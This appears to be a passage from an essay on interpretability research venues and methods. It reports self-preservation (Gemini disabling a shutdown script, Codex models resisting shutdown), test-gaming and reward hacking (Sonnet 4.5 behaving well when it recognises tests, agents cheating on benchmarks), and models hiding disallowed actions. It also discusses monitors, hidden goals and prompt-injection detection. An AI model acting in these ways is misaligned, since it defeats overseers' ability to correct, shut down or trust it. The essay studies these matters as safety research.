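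This system exhausted the volunteers who ran it. Distill's editors sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a submission that they might then have to reject. They also wrote a fair share of the articles themselves, which some critics saw as a kind of corruption, so they held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value. The editors had founded the journal hoping that formal publication would earn academic credit for interactive articles. By 2021 they had concluded that open-minded institutions gave credit for good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones did not credit interactive articles even when a journal published them.

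Olah had by then co-founded Anthropic, where his team continued the Circuits programme. The team's site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, kept Distill's interactive diagrams and running series of articles, but not its independent editor, who could reject articles.

The site also publishes results too small for a paper, in notes that Anthropic described in September 2025 as monthly updates. The October 2026 note covers a single project on the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, weighting them equally even though some are mostly noise. The improved J++ lens sorts activations into groups, averages each group separately and learns how to weight the averages. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Anthropic reports that the new lens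 reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

The note is three paragraphs long and gives no scores. It links to a fuller post on LessWrong, and to the code, the lenses and an online demonstration, so readers can test the claim. One improvement in the J++ lens also came from an earlier LessWrong post. Company sites and forums are therefore not entirely separate venues.

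### Who checks self-published work

No outside reviewer can require authors to add a missing comparison before an article appears on the Thread. Another drawback, according to Distill's editors, is that readers may see work on one organisation's site as mainly that organisation's, which can make researchers from elsewhere less comfortable about collaborating. The editors suggested giving such articles standalone websites that belong to no single institution. The Thread carries Anthropic's name, so it does not offer that neutrality.

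Authors can still ask outsiders for criticism. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this before announcing a new research agenda in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team thanks 16 people for comments on drafts, including several at Anthropic, a direct competitor, and academics such as Stephen Casper of MIT. It published the essay on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where anyone could read the replies. One reply, which thanked Nanda and remarked that "most people pivot quietly", came from a reader who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years.

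Informal review of this kind depends on whom the authors ask. Readers of the essay cannot see what the 16 people objected to or which objections the authors accepted, whereas Distill published its reviews.

Other researchers can also try to repeat the work. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, tested Anthropic's circuit-tracing method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Because the mechanism was already known, the replication could show whether the method finds what it should. But the method requires a model's weights, and outsiders don't have Claude's, so they cannot repeat findings about its internals.

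Company researchers sometimes go through peer review. Sharkey and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their survey of open problems in the journal TMLR. But some of the field's core literature is unreviewed. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 NeurIPS paper and an unreviewed 2025 article from the Thread as examples of research that discovered circuits in large language models. Their overview of methods uses colour to mark which representative works are formally published and which have not been peer reviewed. The researchers chose these works as examples, so the proportions don't show how much of the whole field is unreviewed.

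### Why two company teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that it would instead work on problems it considers critical to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Most of the team's projects now need a "proxy task", which stands in for the real aim and can be measured on today's models. For example, if the aim is to find dangerous goals in future models, researchers can plant a hidden goal in a current model and test whether colleagues who don't know what it is can find it. The team also allows projects driven by curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether they are leading anywhere.

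Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising tests and acting differently in them, and researchers had become better at planting such behaviour in models. Progress on complete reverse engineering had been disappointing, and the team felt it had learned too little from much of its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. They also think AGI might arrive within two to five years, so they particularly value work that could be useful by then. In Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda doubts that researchers can reach a deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI.

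Under the new approach, researchers prefer the simplest method that works, even if it does not look inside the model. In one experiment, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. White-box methods took a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. This suggested that Gemini was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

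Palisade, an outside research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues could not properly investigate this behavior because those models are closed. The reassuring explanation therefore holds for Google's own model but may not hold for a competitor's.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within 18 months.

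One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text could miss more. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Interpretability can help investigators of such incidents find out what drove the model's decisions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

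| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Complete reverse engineering | Full understanding of a model's mechanisms |
| New priority | Problems critical to AGI going well, with progress measured on proxy tasks | Monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour |
| When the work should pay off | Within about 10 years, with particular value placed on the next two to five | Immediately or within 6 to 18 months |
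| Main reasons | Slow progress on the old aim; behaviour in new models that is worth studying | Written reasoning that may reveal less; real incidents to explain |
| Basic research | Short explorations, then a test | Continued study of how models think and generalise |

Both teams are moving from stating safety as an aim towards testing and using their methods on safety problems. Nanda and colleagues do not mention reviewers or awards among their reasons for the change at Google DeepMind, which suggests that conferences had little to do with it. But announcements show what a team intends, and comparing its projects before and after the change would give better evidence of what it did.

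### Audits before a model's release

Developers test models for harmful behaviour before releasing them, and a company's interpretability team can contribute to those tests directly. Nanda and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

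Lindsey's team tried to make the model less aware of the tests by intervening on its activations, a technique known as steering:

new activations = original activations − α**v**

Here **v** is a direction that represents awareness of being in a test, and α sets how much of it the researchers subtract. The team derived **v** from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort.

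The 8% figure may be flawed. If **v** also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour that the researchers measured. Nanda and colleagues do not think this happened, but they consider it important to check. One way to check would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. Nanda and colleagues do not say whether the result affected Anthropic's decision to release the model. The finding clearly changed how Anthropic should read its safety tests, so in that sense it reached the level of use, but it may not have changed what the company did.

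A later audit used a tool that describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation **h** into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the difference between these two as small as possible:

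**h** − rebuild(describe(**h**))

A description that leaves out important information should make **h** harder to rebuild. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being accurate or easy to understand, so a plausible description may still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its answers.

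The tool also helped investigators discover goals planted in a model. In an earlier study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues admire the study but point out that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful investigations therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly addressed this problem. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators using their tool did better than those without it and could succeed without seeing the training data.

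Anthropic's researchers ran these audits on Anthropic's own models. They had access that outsiders lacked, but their employer had a commercial interest in the results.

### A company that sells interpretability

Unlike Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Goodfire is an interpretability company. It sells a product called Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. It publishes its research on the same site as its prices and a form for requesting a demonstration.

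Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding model might copy a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself. The researchers tested three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

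To find a sign of this inside the models, the researchers took the difference between average activations on simple code examples, as in the grammaticality probe. This gave them a direction that accompanies reward hacking. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only in speed tests. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These passages are unrelated to the models' coding tasks, which suggests that the direction represents something like cheating in general.

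Probes built on this signal caught cases that another language model missed when it read the written reasoning. Goodfire also reports that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. A developer could use them to pause training while a model is cheating, or to find and repair tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

The headline rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model might do without cheating. A narrower definition would probably give lower rates. Goodfire also has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, because its own speciality offers an alternative to checking every output with a second language model, which it argues is slow and too expensive. The argument could still be right. Other researchers can check the results more easily than they can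 check an audit of Claude, because the models are open-weight and Goodfire has released a full paper.

AI developers have taken an interest in this business. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire that summer, while its staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Anthropic already backed Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Five years earlier, Cammarata had helped write the essay announcing Distill's closure.

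The talks show that a developer facing a safety problem may pay a great deal for interpretability expertise. They also show a risk for other customers, because a supplier owned by one AI company is less able to independently examine the models of that company's competitors.

### Whether companies follow safety problems or their own interests

Companies may study safety problems simply because they encounter them first. For many years, researchers had discussed models that behave differently in tests, but Nanda and colleagues say nobody had observed more than minor signs of this before 2025. A university group studying GPT-2 could not have found the behaviour that Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5. Here the feasibility route again influences what researchers study, this time drawing them towards safety.

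Companies also have reasons to prefer research questions that suit their products and reputation. Customers do not want a coding agent that cheats, and a cheap monitor saves money. After a security incident, a clear explanation of what went wrong can reassure regulators and help engineers prevent another.

Nanda and colleagues expected readers to suspect that they had changed direction to prove their usefulness to Google. They deny this, saying that they have considerable freedom to pursue long-term impact and that people outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach. The outside support makes the approach more credible but does not show how Google decides which teams to fund. The researchers do acknowledge that their access to frontier models, training data and computing power influences which projects they choose.

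These explanations are hard to separate when a safety problem also harms the product, as reward hacking does. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence. Anthropic had measured 0% misaligned behaviour in a test, which would have looked excellent in public, but its researchers showed that the figure was misleading. A company concerned only with its reputation would have had little reason to look further. Still, readers cannot know how many unflattering findings companies leave unpublished.

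The Gemini experiment is weaker evidence because its conclusion that the model was confused suited Google. But the decisive test only required changing the prompt, so outsiders could repeat it on any model they could use, and Palisade's results show why that is valuable.

A company's interests matter most for dangers that cause no trouble today. A model with a hidden goal might please every customer for years, so its developer would have little commercial reason to look for the goal. Finding it might also require the deep understanding of mechanisms that both teams now treat as a lower priority. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should continue basic science, although members of the team disagree about how much. If companies do less basic science, more of it will be left to universities and nonprofits, which usually cannot inspect the most capable models.

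## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Researchers can publish on LessWrong without a company's backing or a conference's approval. The site began in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he attracted readers interested in both rationality and AI safety. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018, mainly because it thought misaligned AI might be the greatest risk to civilisation. In the forum's FAQ, the team argues that a well-designed forum is now a more promising way to share research than journals and conferences, though these may once have been the best. Its reasons include that researchers can publish immediately and that many readers can rate a post's quality, which the team likens to peer review.

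### Who can post and what readers see

LessWrong moderators check a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. They list rejected submissions on a public page, usually with a reason (LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*). The team announced plans for stricter moderation when many new users wanted to discuss AI but did not share the site's standards of argument (LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*).

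In 2026 LessWrong also extended its automatic rejection of AI-written posts to established users. These users may still include AI-written text in labelled blocks, but newcomers face a near-ban. The moderators want readers to be able to assume that authors believe what they post and can defend it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was drafted from dictation with AI help, and one of its writers worried that the rule would cover it. The moderators replied that the essay was fine.

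Votes then affect how long a post stays visible. According to the site's general FAQ, a vote in favour should mean "I want to see more of this", not that the post is correct. LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma, the points others have awarded to their posts and comments. A newcomer's vote is worth one point, while a user with 1,000 karma can cast a strong vote worth six, and the maximum is 16, as jimrandomh and other members of the site explain. The home page ranks posts by karma and age, so a result that attracts few early votes soon drops off it.

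Moderators also choose about three posts a week to promote as "curated". In January 2025 these went by email to more than 30,000 subscribers, over half of whom typically opened the message. A curated post about a circuit can therefore reach far more people than would review it for a conference.

A non-member's submission to the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong immediately, while the administrators decide whether to admit it to the Forum. Discussion by existing members counts in its favour, so comments serve partly as reviewers' reports. But unlike conference authors, who can't delete a review or ban a reviewer, anyone with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban particular users from commenting.

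### What forum readers want

During the Alignment Forum's trial period, the team asked 34 early users how often they would want to see various kinds of post if the forum had one new post a day. A score of 5 meant a third of all posts, 4 meant one every week or two, and 2 meant one every three or four months.

| Kind of post | Average score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical research on alignment | 4.4 |
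| New machine learning research on alignment | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and why people pursue particular agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

A study of verb agreement would probably belong in the last row, however good it was. The survey is old and tiny, but it fits the Forum's purpose. Authors who want attention there have a reason to include a "theory of impact", the forum users' term for an explanation of how work reduces risk from AI. This encourages authors to state safety as an aim but doesn't require them to test their methods on a safety problem.

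The format also suits unfinished or unsuccessful work. A May 2026 post, *Trying to use NLAs to find out how Qwen 2.5 7B does multiplication*, would need a more confident title at most conferences. (NLAs are the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used in its audits.) Google DeepMind's team used the forums to report disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and to announce its new agenda. Authors can post a research plan before they have any results, and readers can object before anyone has spent a year on it.

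### The logit lens: from forum post to research tool

One of the best-known interpretability methods began as a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*. The largest version of GPT-2 represents each position in a text as 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers modify in turn. After the last layer, the model rescales these numbers and multiplies them by a matrix **W** to produce a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens it knows. The logit lens applies that final step to the activations **h** from an earlier layer:

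logit lens(**h**) = rescale(**h**) × **W**

The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. For instance, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 part of the summary of the GPT-3 paper, including the words "model with 175". Partway through, the leading guess was "million". The model settled on a comma, although the correct word was "billion". In general, early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later layers refined them. The predictions often came close to the final answer well before the last layer.

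The post also claimed that the model discards its input almost immediately. This claim relied on a measure of how much each layer's predictions differed from the final ones. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. That comparison showed a much smaller jump after the first layer, and some words, such as a rare "plasma", remained easy to detect. Nostalgebraist added the new results to the post and credited both commenters. A good reviewer might have asked for the same check, but here anyone could follow the correction. A public notebook also let readers try the method.

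Academics soon adopted the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) lists studies that used it to examine how models learn from examples in a prompt and to interpret weights directly. The paper also reports serious problems with the logit lens. In two other model families, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo, where nostalgebraist had already reported trouble in 2021, it systematically favoured some tokens over others.

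One cause is that different layers can represent the same information in different ways. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix **A** and a vector **b**:

tuned lens(**h**) = logit lens(**Ah** + **b**)

Training adjusts **A** and **b** until the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The new lens was more accurate and less biased. When the researchers removed the directions that mattered most to the lens, the model's output also tended to change a lot, which is evidence that the lens uses some of the same information as the model. They also used the sequence of predictions to detect, often with near-perfect accuracy, when an attacker had hidden instructions in the model's input (prompt injection).

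That experiment reaches the level of test. The original post had no stated safety aim; nostalgebraist was trying to understand GPT-2. The post still found an audience despite the forum's preference for alignment research, and its observation became useful for safety about three years later. It took academic work to find out how often the logit lens failed and to improve it. Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that critics consider it a largely incomplete account of what causes a model's output.

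A single success cannot show how often forum posts lead to papers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to count forum posts by topic or track whether they reach the academic literature. Such a study would be fairly easy to do, since LessWrong offers an interface for downloading its posts.

### The argument over whether interpretability helps

Neel Nanda has probably done more than anyone to bring forum readers into interpretability. Nanda wrote annotated reading lists and a series describing 200 concrete open problems, which gave newcomers somewhere to start. Nanda also listed 20 theories of impact for interpretability. One was that people could audit a model for deception by examining parts of its internals, even if they never understood the whole. Another was that understanding today's models would help predict how future ones behave.

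In February 2023 Stephen Casper began a series of 12 posts criticizing the field with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. Casper supported interpretability in principle but argued that most of the research was unproductive, because engineers working on real problems hardly used the tools. According to Casper, researchers picked examples that worked, studied toy tasks and relied on people to spend many hours explaining each mechanism. They also judged interpretability too generously. If a simpler method can fix a model's error, Casper argued, another method should get no extra credit for looking inside the model.

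A commenter from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, partly agreed. The commenter thought too much additional effort might be going into interpretability, but cared more about the quality and direction of the work than about how many people were doing it. The commenter also thought the lack of useful tools might be justified if researchers had a clear plan that would take years to produce results, and wanted to see more such plans written down.

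Six months later, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. Its main objection was that almost anything people hope to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. Segerie pointed out that researchers usually notice a surprising behaviour first and look for its mechanism afterwards. For example, they can find out through testing that a model has suddenly learned to copy repeated text, even if they don't know about induction heads.

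Segerie considered deception the hardest case. Explaining how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John" does not show how to find a deceptive model. A complete list of a model's features would not show this either, because a feature for guns might only mean that the model can recognise a gun. A deceptive model also might not be planning anything when someone inspects it. It could behave well because that is a good general strategy, and plan a betrayal only when it gets the chance. Segerie preferred to make deception less likely, partly by keeping models' reasoning in readable English and monitoring it.

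Segerie also thought that the field attracted too many newcomers. At ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. These figures come from a critic and cover only a few programmes, but they suggest that the safety community was steering beginners towards interpretability more strongly than its theories of impact justified.

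The post received 337 points on LessWrong, the highest score among posts that link to the logit lens. A technical study of weight matrices received 200, and the announcement of *AuditBench* received 81. Forum readers evidently favor arguments about where the field should go, though older posts have had more time to collect votes and Casper's opening post received only 46.

In the highest-scoring reply on the Alignment Forum, Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind, strongly disagreed. He argued that demanding a detailed plan is the wrong way to judge new science, because a breakthrough can open up possibilities that nobody could have imagined. This is a serious answer, but it could justify basic research on almost anything, so it doesn't show that interpretability deserves more people than other safety work. Another commenter objected that some of Segerie's arguments would count against any attempt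 to build aligned AI. For example, interpretability might help developers make models more capable, but so might most methods of making models do what people want.

Later events have given both sides some support. A black-box tool did best in *AuditBench*, and a change of prompt settled why Gemini resisted shutdown, as Segerie would have expected. On the other hand, by altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, Anthropic showed that the model's test score was misleading. Segerie also gave 60% odds to a set of hypotheses under which models would do their important reasoning in readable text. That now looks less certain, given the problems Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve without writing out its reasoning. Segerie has since acknowledged that some claims in the post were wrong and has become more optimistic about interpretability, but stands by the post's advice on priorities.

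### How the debate has changed since 2025

Google DeepMind's team accepted much of what Casper had asked for when it adopted proxy tasks and a preference for the simplest method that works. Critics now worry about the opposite mistake. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the related Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers who look inside models must compete on the same scores as black-box methods that take much less effort, so the work that survives will be whatever scores best, even if it explains little. This is a danger when the proxy task is far from the eventual problem, but dropping the comparison would bring back the generous grading that Casper criticised.

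Other writers have questioned whether full understanding is possible. *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?*, a write-up of a debate, draws on Segerie and on Connor Leahy, another early critic. One team in the debate argued that nobody has even a candidate theory that would completely explain any sufficiently complex model. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to the related claim that a model could hide deception as securely as a cipher hides a message. The post says such models could exist in principle but argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, because training finds only algorithms that a network can learn.

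Outside the forums, a Stanford academic's essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, addresses people who think AI advances through engineering results and doesn't much need understanding. It suggests that even they should hope someone else is pursuing understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, written by a blogger with long ties to LessWrong, describes how researchers gave up hope of finding one true technique and how the field has recently become exciting again.

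### Weaknesses of forum publication

Nobody has to check a forum post. Two readers happened to improve the logit lens, but a post by someone who interests the regulars less may get no careful readers. One user has complained that comments made after the first few days get little attention, however good they are, which is a particular problem for replications because they take time. Forum norms also tolerate exaggeration that a reviewer would probably challenge. Segerie openly overstated the claims in one post so that readers would dispute them. That post did benefit from informal review, since Segerie thanked 14 people for their help, including Casper, Nanda and a co-author of the Mary-and-John study it criticised.

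Alignment Forum members' opinions count most, but membership can be hard to get. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes a doctoral student in interpretability who applied twice in 2020, never received an answer, and could not reply to comments on a post they had helped write. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator explains that the main test is whether they would reliably promote a person's comments, but has difficulty saying what makes a comment good. This approach tends to select people who already write like members.

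Members also share assumptions about which dangers matter. Segerie and many of the people who replied agreed that an AI catastrophe was worth worrying about, but disagreed about how to prevent one. Segerie described auditing for deception as the main motive for interpretability research, whereas Casper pointed out that AI can go wrong in many ways without deception. The forums' blind spot is roughly the opposite of the one at NLP conferences.

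Casper also criticised the community for giving new names to old ideas. Its work on superposition, the overlap between a network's features, resembles older academic research on "disentanglement". The forums have no rule like ACL's that authors must cite relevant refereed work. Academics can overlook forum research too. Segerie mentions a paper on making models run faster that uses a method very similar to the logit lens but does not cite it.

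Influence on a forum is also hard to turn into a university job. Papers credit the logit lens to a pseudonym, and an appointments committee is unlikely to know what 337 points on LessWrong means. Some forum writers therefore publish in journals as well. Nanda and Casper both contributed to the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in TMLR that September. It serves much the same purpose as Nanda's list of 200 problems, but took eight months longer to publish and is easier to put on an academic CV.

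## Sparse autoencoders: one method followed through all four kinds of venue

Researchers have published work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in all four kinds of venue, so the dates show how soon those in each venue took up the method and found its faults. NLP researchers tried something similar in 2018, and members of the Alignment Forum developed the modern version in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic applied it to Claude, and conferences then accepted dozens of papers that refined or used it. In early 2025, several groups reported that simpler methods did better on practical tasks.

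### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A model may represent more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a direction across many neurons, with directions that overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

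If that is right, every activation is a sum of a few features. In an example from the forum explainer *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a model outputs "prince" because its activation is 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. Researchers see only the total. An SAE tries to recover both the features and their amounts, without being given a list of features in advance.

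Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = c₁**f**₁ + c₂**f**₂ + …

Here **x** is the activation, and the rows of the matrix M are the features **f**₁, **f**₂ and so on, each of length 1. The first line measures how far **x** points along each feature, adds an adjustment **b**, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). The second line rebuilds the activation from the amounts that remain. Training adjusts M and **b** to make this loss as small as possible:

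loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total amount of all features, and α sets its weight.

Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the SAE has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation measures 1.2, 1.6 and 2 along them. With adjustments of −1.6, −1.6 and 0, only the third feature stays active, at 2, and it rebuilds the activation exactly. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The first two features could also rebuild the activation exactly, in amounts of 1.2 and 1.6, but the loss would be 0.28, so training favours using the third feature alone.

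As a side effect, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Lowering the third feature's amount from 2 to 1.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but cuts the penalty from 0.2 to 0.195, so the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1975.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a fault that matters more for safety. In "absorption", a specialised feature activates in place of a general feature that should also be active. An SAE might have one feature for lying and another for lying about test results. If the second carries all the information when the model lies about test results, the first stays at zero, and an auditor who watches only the first would miss the lie.

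### From sparse coding to the Alignment Forum

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is much older than the method itself. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of research on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to model the visual cortex. Lamsiyah and colleagues identify a precedent at the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, where Trifonov and colleagues presented sparse, interpretable representations of sentences. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the layers of a language model.

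The idea gained a new purpose in 2022, when Anthropic researchers published evidence of superposition in toy models. Late that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on the Alignment Forum. They made artificial activations from known features and found, contrary to some initial expectations, that a very simple autoencoder could recover those features.

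The method struggled on real language models, and Conjecture's code was proprietary. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* describes how other forum members repeated the artificial experiment and released their own code. It also mentions that Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had replicated the experiment. In April 2023 the original project published slides with results on extremely small models, which *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* calls "very small and scrappy". A conference would hardly have accepted either the slides or the partial replication, but they kept other researchers informed while the method was still unreliable.

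Cunningham and colleagues, who included Sharkey, made the method work on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million weights. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from passages that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored well above individual neurons and three other alternatives in the early layers, but hardly any better in the last.

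The researchers also used the Mary-and-John task. They could change which name the model chose by editing fewer SAE features than components from a standard statistical decomposition. But the SAE lost information. Replacing one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

The paper's introduction mentions AI systems that might deceive people, and its conclusion describes the hope of a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model won't behave dangerously. The experiments concern names, apostrophes and closing brackets, so safety is only a stated aim. AI safety funding still helped pay for the work: one author had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, another had an Open Philanthropy grant, and a third was in the MATS programme.

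Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and ICLR published it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the authors in a different order. The idea took about a year and a half to get from a forum post to the proceedings of a major conference.

### Anthropic's reports and the wave of new designs

Anthropic published its own results on the Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023, a few weeks after the Cunningham preprint. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on activations from 8 billion data points, and the largest had 131,072 features. Anthropic's short summary under the same title (2023) highlights an SAE that split the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

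In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The work required access to Claude's weights, so no outsider could have done it. Anthropic also let the public try "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum reader welcomed the report but objected that the researchers had named features after the passages that activated them most strongly. The reader argued that most of the text that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature had nothing to do with the bridge, so the name could give a "false sense of security". The danger would be greater with a feature named "deception".

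Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many universities then proposed better designs. TopK SAEs, from an OpenAI team, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active features, which avoids underestimating how strong those features are. BatchTopK applies the limit to many inputs together, so a complicated sentence can have more features than a simple one. Google DeepMind's Gated SAEs use separate steps to determine whether a feature is present and how strong it is, and its JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest small sets of broad features inside larger sets that include more specific ones. Gated SAEs appeared at NeurIPS 2024, TopK at ICLR 2025 and Matryoshka at ICML 2025.

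Such papers offer the kind of score that suits conference reviewers, here a lower reconstruction error at the same number of active features. But a lower error does not guarantee better features. The ICML paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features.

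Small choices can also change results a great deal. In an experiment described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) ran SAEs on untrained models. Common quality scores, including automated interpretability scores, were broadly similar for untrained and trained models. NLP researchers had found the same weakness in probes years earlier.

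### The tests that changed opinion

Until 2025, hardly anyone had published a comparison in which SAEs lost to simpler methods on a practical task. That January, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from a public list of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept.

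In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. In the detection test, each method had to recognise text containing the concept. In the detection scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

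| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
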